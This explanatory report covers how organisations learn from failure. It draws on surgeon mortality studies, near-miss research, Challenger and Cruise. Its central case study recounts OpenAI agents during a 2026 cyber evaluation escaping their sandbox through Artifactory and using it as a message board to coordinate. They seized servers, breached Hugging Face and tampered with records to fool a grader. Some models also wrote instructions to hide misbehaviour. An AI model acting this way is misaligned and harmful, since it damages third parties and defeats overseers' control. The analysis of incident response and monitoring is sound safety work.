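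Each death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19% higher odds that a later patient would die. Each death among other surgeons' patients at the same hospital was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, although the evidence for this was weaker. Each of a surgeon's own successes lowered the odds by about 0.7%, and colleagues' successes had no clear effect. On these figures, it took about 24 successes to offset one death. Surgeons had about 32 successes for every death, so overall they improved with practice.

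KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory. A surgeon may blame the death of their own patient on bad luck or a weak heart but the death of a colleague's patient on the colleague's technique, and so look for a lesson only in the colleague's case. But the researchers did not ask the surgeons what they thought, and they acknowledge that their data cannot identify the cause. For example, a surgeon who loses a patient might lose confidence, which would produce the same results.

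When the researchers let the effect of a patient's death vary with the surgeon's earlier successes, deaths were associated with better later results only after about 275 successes. The surgeons averaged about 92 operations each in the data, so most of them probably never reached that number.

Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, later faced an accusation of academic fraud over a different article, as Seadle describes in *The Many Co-Authors Project*. The accusation makes it more valuable for other researchers to confirm the surgeon study's findings, though it is not evidence against them.

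*Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare* (Park, 2023) provides partial confirmation from California, using data on 307 surgeons, 177,574 bypass operations and 4,216 deaths between 2003 and 2018. Surgeons' results improved with their first patient deaths, then worsened after a certain number. That number was higher for surgeons who had trained at leading hospitals, held a respected professional fellowship or spent most of their time on patients. Deaths among colleagues' patients were also associated with better results, and Park found no clear point at which this stopped.

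In Park's explanation, each death gives a surgeon more to learn from but reduces the motivation to learn. In interviews with 25 surgeons and other physicians, one recalled serious bleeding after an operation, possibly caused by faulty technique, and said "my ego made me look at all the other possible options". Another said that repeated failures would make them doubt whether they deserved to be a surgeon. Too much self-blame of this kind could also make someone stop learning. Some explanations that blamed outside causes may have been correct. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, reports that the researchers thought some of the repeated failures were beyond the surgeons' control.

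In the Massachusetts study, after a patient died, the surgeon's results could get worse while colleagues' results improved, so a hospital could learn from a failure even if the person responsible did not. Deaths at other hospitals had no clear effect, perhaps because surgeons seldom heard the details. AI developers, however, sometimes learn from each other's incidents. The Hugging Face breach, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

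### A flaw in the usual method

Many studies have reported that organisations learn from failure. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found that a common statistical method can produce this result even when nobody has learned anything. The method predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures.

Suppose a surgeon has the same 1% risk of failure in every operation and never improves. Divide the surgeon's career into stretches that each end with a failure. Within each stretch, the failure comes when the number of successes is at its highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. But over the whole career, successes keep accumulating while the risk stays at 1%. The method can fit both patterns only by estimating that earlier failures made later ones less likely.

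Bennett and Snyder created 1,000 sets of random results of this kind, each with 1,000 operations. The method gave the correct answer, that no learning had occurred, for less than 1% of the sets. They then applied it to 41,704 liver transplants in the United States and found strong apparent learning from patients' deaths. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large. The method therefore could not show that the transplant centres had learned anything.

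They also tried a simpler method, which tests only whether a recent death changes the next patient's risk. Among about 111,600 transplants, the risk of dying within a day was normally a little over 1%. After a death of this kind at the same centre, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher. Learning should lower the risk, not raise it, but the estimate is imprecise, and a shortage of experienced staff could cause two deaths in a row. The method would also miss lessons that a hospital takes years to put into practice.

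This flaw makes people seem to learn more from failures than they do, so it cannot easily explain why the Massachusetts surgeons did worse after their own patients died. It casts more doubt on the early improvement that Park found in California. Park gave older deaths less weight and tested for one part of the problem, but still compared each surgeon's deaths with the total number of operations. Bennett and Snyder had found that using total operations instead of successes produced much the same false result. The later decline in California is harder to dismiss because the bias would have made the surgeons appear to improve.

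The paper won *Strategy Science*'s best paper award in 2026. The award committee said the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions" about learning in organisations, according to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026).

### Do organisations learn from large failures?

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from rocket launches. In 2010, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations became more likely to launch successfully as their failed launches accumulated, and that they learned more from larger failures. Bennett and Snyder list this study among those that used the flawed method, and warn that adding up losses from failures, instead of counting the failures, can cause the same problem. Organisations may well have learned from failed launches, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

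It is reasonable to expect organisations to learn more from large failures. A lost rocket is hard to ignore, and the people who paid for it will want to know what happened. KC and colleagues also speculate that a manager may lose their job after a large failure, and that the replacement can then examine it as somebody else's failure, which the surgeons seemed to find easier. If so, organisations learn partly by replacing managers who did not learn from their own failures.

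An organisation may not learn quickly even from a large failure. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 because of faulty software, and another crashed for the same reason in March 2019.

How clear the cause is also matters. In *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, Schulze, Barlow and Angus write that the quantitative evidence for learning comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes easy to identify. They are less sure that organisations learn when failures are common and their causes unclear. A model that deletes a customer's files leaves a clear record, but if thousands of users slowly become more dependent on a chatbot, the developer will find it much harder to say what its product contributed, and easier to blame something else.

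### Experiments on blame

Laboratory experiments can test the effect of blame more directly, because the researchers can choose which explanation for failure to give participants. In *Effects of Attributions on Group Communication and Performance*, Bazarova and Hancock gave three-person groups two decision-making tasks to do by computer. They told every group that it had failed the first task, regardless of how well it had done. They then led the members to blame themselves, each other, the group as a whole or the circumstances.

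The explanation affected how the groups worked together and how well they did on the second task. Since the researchers had invented the failure and chosen the explanation, real differences in performance on the first task could not have caused these effects. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the surgeon studies that an explanation can change later performance. But these were small groups doing short tasks, with no product to protect and no risk of a lawsuit.

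Myers, Staats and Gino (2014), in *'My Bad!'*, examined failures where it was unclear who was responsible. They treat this uncertainty as a factor that can affect whether people blame themselves, and therefore what they learn. This applies closely to Anthropic and Irregular, because each had some reason to think the other should have checked the test environment.

However, an organisation that blames its own people may not learn much either. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said between 2% and 5%, but they said between 70% and 90% were treated as if they did. These are rough guesses, but they suggest why staff might hide their mistakes. If a developer dismisses an engineer after every incident, staff may soon report fewer incidents even if just as many occur.

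### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers judge a near miss by its outcome, so they count it as a success and feel safer, even though the calculated risk is the same. In the studies of blame, by contrast, people knew that something had gone wrong.

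In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, all participants saw the same data on how often failures occurred, but only some also read about earlier near misses. This design separates how safe people feel from the statistical risk. Someone who already knows that the risk is 10% has no reason to lower that estimate after a lucky escape. In real life nobody knows the exact risk, so it can be reasonable to feel slightly safer after an event passes without harm.

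Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied why some near misses make people complacent and others make them act. They define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Their scenarios included a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig threatened by a storm. Their main finding, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), is that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks.

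The effect can reverse if people see the same event as a disaster that almost happened. If a hurricane brings down a tree a metre from a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe in hurricanes, or that the other trees need cutting back. The experiments used imagined situations, so they are better evidence about how people interpret a near miss than about how much risk a company would accept with its own money.

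Anthropic's first account of its 2026 incidents may contain an example. In it, Anthropic was encouraged that its research model had stopped by itself. It later checked by running replays, and only then found evidence that this good outcome had depended heavily on chance.

Organisations may blame others for failures and take credit for near misses for the same reason. Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Tinsley as saying that people protect their egos by attributing past events to what they controlled instead of chance. This is self-serving attribution applied to success. The remedies differ, because a developer that blames others needs to investigate its incidents more carefully, while one that misreads near misses may not be investigating them at all, since nobody has reported a problem.

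### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had gone ahead even though engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching the evening before. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold could cause the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, to fail.

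Engineers had recorded damage to O-rings on earlier flights, but NASA came to treat each shuttle's safe return as further evidence that the design was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety standard without disaster until people regard the breach as normal. On her account, the managers were competent and sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

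An invented example shows how the same flight can support opposite conclusions. Suppose NASA thinks there is a 10% chance that the seals are dangerous. Safe seals would suffer damage on 5% of flights and never cause a disaster. Dangerous seals would suffer damage on half of all flights, and one in ten of those flights would end in disaster. A shuttle now returns with a damaged seal:

| What NASA records | Chance of this if the seals are safe | Chance of this if they are dangerous | New estimate that they are dangerous |
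|---|---|---|---|
| "The shuttle returned" | 100% | 95% | 9.5% |
| "The shuttle returned with a damaged seal" | 5% | 45% | 50% |

If NASA records ten such flights only as safe returns, its estimate of the danger falls to about 6%, even though the first damaged seal should already have raised it to 50%. NASA makes this mistake without blaming anyone else or miscalculating, because it leaves out the seal damage, which is the most important part of the result.

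### Does the same drift happen at AI companies?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same pressures as the organisations behind *Challenger* and two other disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had grown used to dealing with small faults informally, and important information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Competition with Airbus encouraged Boeing to modify an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, and Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the regulator.

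They identify four causes of drift. Competition makes caution look like delay, so people who want to stop have to prove there is a danger. Past success creates false confidence. Departments fail to share information with each other. Outside regulators become less independent of the companies they oversee. Barkett and colleagues find all four in AI development, where companies compete to release models, treat earlier releases as evidence of safety, separate safety staff from product staff, and write and enforce most of their own rules.

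The parallel with self-certification is convincing, and OpenAI's decision to release Astra fits it. But OpenAI also chose the stricter label for Astra on mixed evidence, which a company that had grown used to danger would probably not have done. Anthropic has let METR criticise its reasoning in public. These examples do not rule out drift, since Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can drift while following every safety procedure. Their argument is therefore hard to refute, because even careful behaviour would not count clearly against it.

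Inferring safety from the absence of disaster is not always logically invalid, because a clean record can be good evidence against dangers that would have appeared by now. NASA's mistake was different, because its record was not clean. AI developers should look at what happened during the months without a disaster, including attempted escapes and blocked attacks, before taking reassurance from them.

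A larger weakness is that Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that all ended in disaster. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how drift leads to an accident but not how often it does. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 organisations suffer a disaster, and that all ten had drifted beforehand. If 80% of the other organisations had also drifted, an organisation that drifts has about a 1.2% chance of disaster, barely more than the average of 1%. If only 10% of the others had drifted, its chance is about 9%, and the three cases are equally consistent with either figure.

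Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. They take this as evidence that the problem is general, and it may well be. But if nearly every organisation drifts and few have disasters, finding drift at an AI company is little help in judging how close it is to a disaster. To learn more, researchers would have to choose organisations before knowing what happened to them, then compare those that drifted with those that did not.

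Barkett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI companies are drifting. They accept that revised safety policies and the loss of safety researchers could be signs of either drift or an organisation learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI companies know far more about such risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but doubt that this knowledge is enough unless the companies change how they work.

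Some of their recommendations make sense even if drift seldom ends in disaster. They want safety staff to be able to stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want each new generation of models to need its own evidence of safety, and each stage of a release to begin only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. The people who want to go ahead would then bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA before its schedule began to slip.

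They suggest telling drift from learning by comparing the dates of policy changes with those of other events. A company that is learning should change its policy when it discovers something new about safety, and one that is drifting should do so when competitors move. The test could work well for some changes, such as one that follows a rival's release by a few days. It will work less well when a company's own new model approaches a threshold, as happened before some of Anthropic's revisions, because the model gives the company new information about the danger and a commercial reason to raise the limit at the same time.

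## Did OpenAI's early explanations delay its response before the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They could see that the company's own models were responsible, so they did not blame outsiders. But in July they treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software, repaired it and restarted the tests. That diagnosis probably delayed a fuller response, although poor communication inside the company may explain just as much of the delay.

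Most of what the public knows about those weeks comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026.

### May: notes in a software store

OpenAI trains and tests its models as agents, which can run programs and work on a task for hours or days. Each agent has its own sandbox. Most should have had no contact with other agents, and many should have had no internet access. OpenAI still let them install software through Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from the internet and stores them. Because Artifactory was online, it was a possible way out of the sandbox.

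On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task during training, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. OpenAI later found that an agent had first done this on 20 April. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were using Artifactory as a message board to post their own.

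By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what the team thought was happening or whom it told. Training continued, so either somebody judged that the agents were still safe to run or nobody considered whether they were.

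According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered two other cases of similar behaviour on 25 May. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it was searching for and made them up. In the other, a model uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it. OpenAI did not publish its reports on these cases until September.

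In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". Staff who saw these cases as material for a research paper would have had little reason to ask whether to stop the training.

### June: the alert that did not stop the test

The next warning came from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the most a model could do. On 26 June, agents taking the test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of Artifactory.

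The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and correctly concluded that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not explained this advice, but signs of hacking may have looked normal in a hacking test. The decision implied that the agents were safe to run at their current level even though they had escaped some of their limits. Nothing outside OpenAI had visibly gone wrong, and Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people often feel safer after a near miss of this kind.

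The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week, running their own commands on it and using it to share credentials and results with one another.

### July: a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that somebody had created an unauthorised user and changed the software, which meant OpenAI no longer controlled Artifactory. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.

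On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used to become administrators, limited the kinds of request they could make and rebuilt Artifactory. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

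OpenAI allowed the cyber tests to restart on 7 July. This decision implied that closing the known flaw made the tests safe to run again, even without a new check on what the agents were trying to do. Researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days.

The repair worked for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but an agent got through just after midnight on 8 July. Agents had set up another message board by that evening. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

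### OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI seems to have assumed at this point that the attacker was somebody else, which is the closest it came to attributing the incident to an external cause.

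The assumption was understandable, since Hugging Face is an obvious target for many attackers. But OpenAI had dealt with a break-in by its own agents less than two weeks earlier. Some of its agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, though it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about this yet.

Meanwhile, on 19 July, the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched credentials taken in its incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

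OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets to realise that its models were responsible. thezvi argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the model had not worked hard to hide from the company and that "OpenAI just didn't look". Later evidence mostly supports this. Some agents tampered with records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool the test's automated grader, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

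OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to better detect this kind of behaviour.

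### From a security incident to misaligned models

OpenAI's first public account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), described the test environment as "highly isolated" and the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Its main lesson was that security and safety had to keep pace with what models can do. It also listed alignment among the things OpenAI needed to strengthen, so the company had not ruled out a fault in the models.

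A week later OpenAI added that the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. This was true, but OpenAI did not mention in the update that agents had also escaped through Artifactory in May, or that staff had seen signs of it. OpenAI first spoke publicly about the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

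By 26 August, OpenAI had changed its explanation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the models' actions misaligned and identified four contributing patterns. The agents cheated to get a higher score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

OpenAI also found that its own training had encouraged some of this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training system rewarded it for a correct answer. During one of the training runs used to produce the model that led the intrusion, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often. OpenAI now saw its training as part of the cause, and a software patch could not fix that.

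Of the two documents OpenAI published that day, the technical report states that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account states that they "should have". Only the second wording implies that staff made a mistake. Axios reported more bluntly that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

The technical report also attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This comes close to blaming chance, but OpenAI's own evidence suggests otherwise. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. Agents had started message boards in May, in June and again within a day or so of the restart. The three conditions were therefore likely to occur together whenever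 OpenAI ran this test with this model.

In September, OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". That summer, Anthropic had changed its explanation of its own incidents in much the same way.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal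 research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the board. The agents believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

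Impossible tasks probably did much to start this. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken through the intended flaw. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many agents concluded in their written reasoning that their task was impossible and then looked for a way to cheat.

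Many agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but joined in anyway. A few refused. The attack shrank partly because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators identified as its most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them, but do not know what it was. If the shutdown was accidental, Hugging Face was partly lucky that the intrusion went no further.

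OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its own investigation and repairs were adequate. The review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one agent's record from before the rebuild. They therefore could not examine why the on-call staff had let the test continue or what OpenAI's leaders knew on 5 July.

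OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI to read it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where the investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. For the decisions of late June and early July, that would mean reading staff messages and interviewing the people on call. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked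 it to preserve documents, so some of this evidence may still emerge.

### Did a wrong diagnosis lead to a narrow repair?

The July repair changed the software but not the model. The agents that built the new message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI later found that this training had reinforced unauthorised collaboration, which erasing the board could not undo. OpenAI has since written that the wider implications of the board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when the tests resumed.

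OpenAI's mistake resembles that of the manager who blames his team. It believed its models were safe to run in these sandboxes, so when the models escaped, it looked for the fault in Artifactory. But the comparison is imperfect, because the flaw in Artifactory was real and the agents could not have taken control in that way without it. There was also only one round of repair and restart before the intrusion, so the case is not evidence that a false belief grew stronger over time.

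Responders who expected the models to keep looking for a way out would have responded differently. They could have kept the tests paused, cut off access to Artifactory or monitored the agents' reasoning, all of which OpenAI did after 20 July. OpenAI could also have given the agents the standing instructions and supporting software that it uses in its products. In experiments after the incident, these safeguards made the models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task, though they might not have worked as well once hundreds of agents were encouraging one another.

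### Did the information reach the people in charge?

A team knew about the message board in late May, and so did the responders on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. Information similarly failed to reach the right people before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Splitting up information like this can make a narrow diagnosis look reasonable. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the models will keep trying to escape no matter what staff fix. Suppose also that each warning sign is four times as likely if this is true than if it is false. A leader who knows about one sign should raise the estimate to about 31% and may reasonably settle for a patch. A leader who knows about all three should raise it to about 88%, if the signs are independent.

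OpenAI's researchers also seem to have already been treating escapes as a fault in a model while its security staff were treating them as a fault in the software. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that OpenAI published an account of alignment problems in another internal model on 20 July, the day before it announced the intrusion as a security incident. OpenAI had paused access to that model because of its behaviour.

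However, poor communication cannot explain the decision of 27 June, because the people who made it knew about the board and the route into the network. Even if they had told their leaders everything, the leaders might have agreed with them.

### Were the models simply more capable than expected?

Staff could not have patched a flaw nobody knew about, and the agents escaped in July through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just closed. OpenAI had also acted quickly once it found the first break-in, and reported the flaw to JFrog within a day. What followed surprised specialists, including an outside investigator who titled her essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

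But the agents had already found and used one previously unknown flaw on 26 June, so by the time of the restart OpenAI had good evidence that they might do it again. A second escape from the sandbox was foreseeable, even though the scale of the attack on Hugging Face was hard to foresee.

The number of agents made a second escape more likely. If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a new way out of its sandbox, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will escape. If that agent can post its method on a message board, others can follow. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had achieved things together that even a very long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. OpenAI had therefore misjudged the safe deployment level as well as the models' abilities.

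The models' skill explains why the July patch failed, but not why OpenAI restarted the tests on such a large scale after seeing what the agents had done. A narrow diagnosis and poor communication better explain that decision, and each probably made the other worse.

Stopping ExploitGym earlier might not have prevented the intrusion. If staff had stopped it on 27 June, made the same repairs and restarted it, the same model would have faced the same impossible tasks with Artifactory still available, and would probably have escaped again. To prevent the intrusion, OpenAI needed to understand that the models would keep looking for a way out, and to limit or monitor them.

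### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the main model in July and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing.

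The company also now tells responders to pause the activity when these monitors raise the most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The June alert came from a different kind of tool, but it was genuine, so under the same rule staff would have paused the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI also plans to alert senior staff to unauthorised coordination between agents.

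Other changes follow from the August explanation. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. If it still saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, it would have much less reason to make these changes.

OpenAI was slower to change what it told the public. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German coding wiki and that the company had known for weeks without disclosing it. Researchers traced the activity to mid-May and reportedly counted more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, but agreed it needed standards for disclosing such incidents.

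OpenAI published a framework later that month. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can now report misaligned behaviour for investigation and ask the company to disclose it, although technical staff decide whether to disclose it. A team like the one that noticed the message board in May now has a clear way to report what it finds.

OpenAI disclosed six more cases alongside the framework. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one in which models used an internal software repository as a message board while looking for missing files, much as they had before the Hugging Face intrusion. By late September, OpenAI had also notified dozens of organisations its models might have affected, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), and was still reviewing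 past activity.

### Reports before repairs

Two of the six cases involved the summaries that a model writes for itself to continue a long task. An unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of these summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. IT-Online reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. According to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered the problem in Sol on 9 July, two days after it had allowed the cyber tests to restart with Sol among the models.

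Under the new framework, OpenAI can publish such reports before it has fully dealt with the behaviour. Outsiders can then question its explanation while it is still deciding what to fix, which they could not do in early July. But according to ITPro, OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to estimate how many agents OpenAI can safely run.

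## What do self-driving cars show about limits and blame?

Makers of self-driving cars can count the miles their cars drive, so outsiders who know the number of crashes can estimate a crash rate, but they can't make a similar estimate from OpenAI's incident reports. Each system also has an operating domain, the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive and estimates that it is safe, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather.

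Government agencies also investigate crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends changes, but it does not assign fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and can suspend permits for driverless cars.

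### Cruise: the other driver

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The taxi ran over her, stopped for an instant, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet.

Much of what we know about what happened next comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It found that early news reports had blamed the taxi without mentioning the Nissan, and that Cruise's leaders became "fixated" on correcting them. Cruise told reporters that its car had stopped immediately after the impact, and showed them a video that left out the dragging.

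An engineer reported the dragging to colleagues at 3:45 the next morning, and senior leaders discussed it within about three hours. They chose not to correct the public statement, and staff kept giving reporters the false version into the afternoon. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met officials that day. In most of those meetings, Cruise tried to play the full video and waited for questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. When city police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption, they immediately asked about the second movement.

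The engineering company Exponent examined the initial collision separately from what the taxi did next. Cruise's explanation of the collision was largely right. The woman landed in the taxi's lane about 0.8 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the taxi's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also kept it from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane. An attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and stayed where they were.

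The Nissan driver was a but-for cause of all the pedestrian's injuries, and Cruise's software was also a but-for cause of those from the dragging. Because Cruise's leaders had a true explanation for the first impact, they gave too little weight to the software's role in the dragging, much as Kelley's discounting principle would predict.

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. It was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, which is good evidence that such injuries were rare. But the engineers were worried about what the car would do with a person underneath it, and those miles included only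 one known case of that, in which the car had responded wrongly.

The DMV forced the change when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service in every city and recalled 950 vehicles. Within a month of the accident, it had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still.

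Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). Quinn Emanuel was candid about the facts, and prosecutors gave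 Cruise credit for publishing the firm's report, but its finding on intent was more lenient than the charge Cruise later accepted.

### Tesla: the person behind the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. According to the owner's manual, it is designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic. But the software allowed drivers to use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

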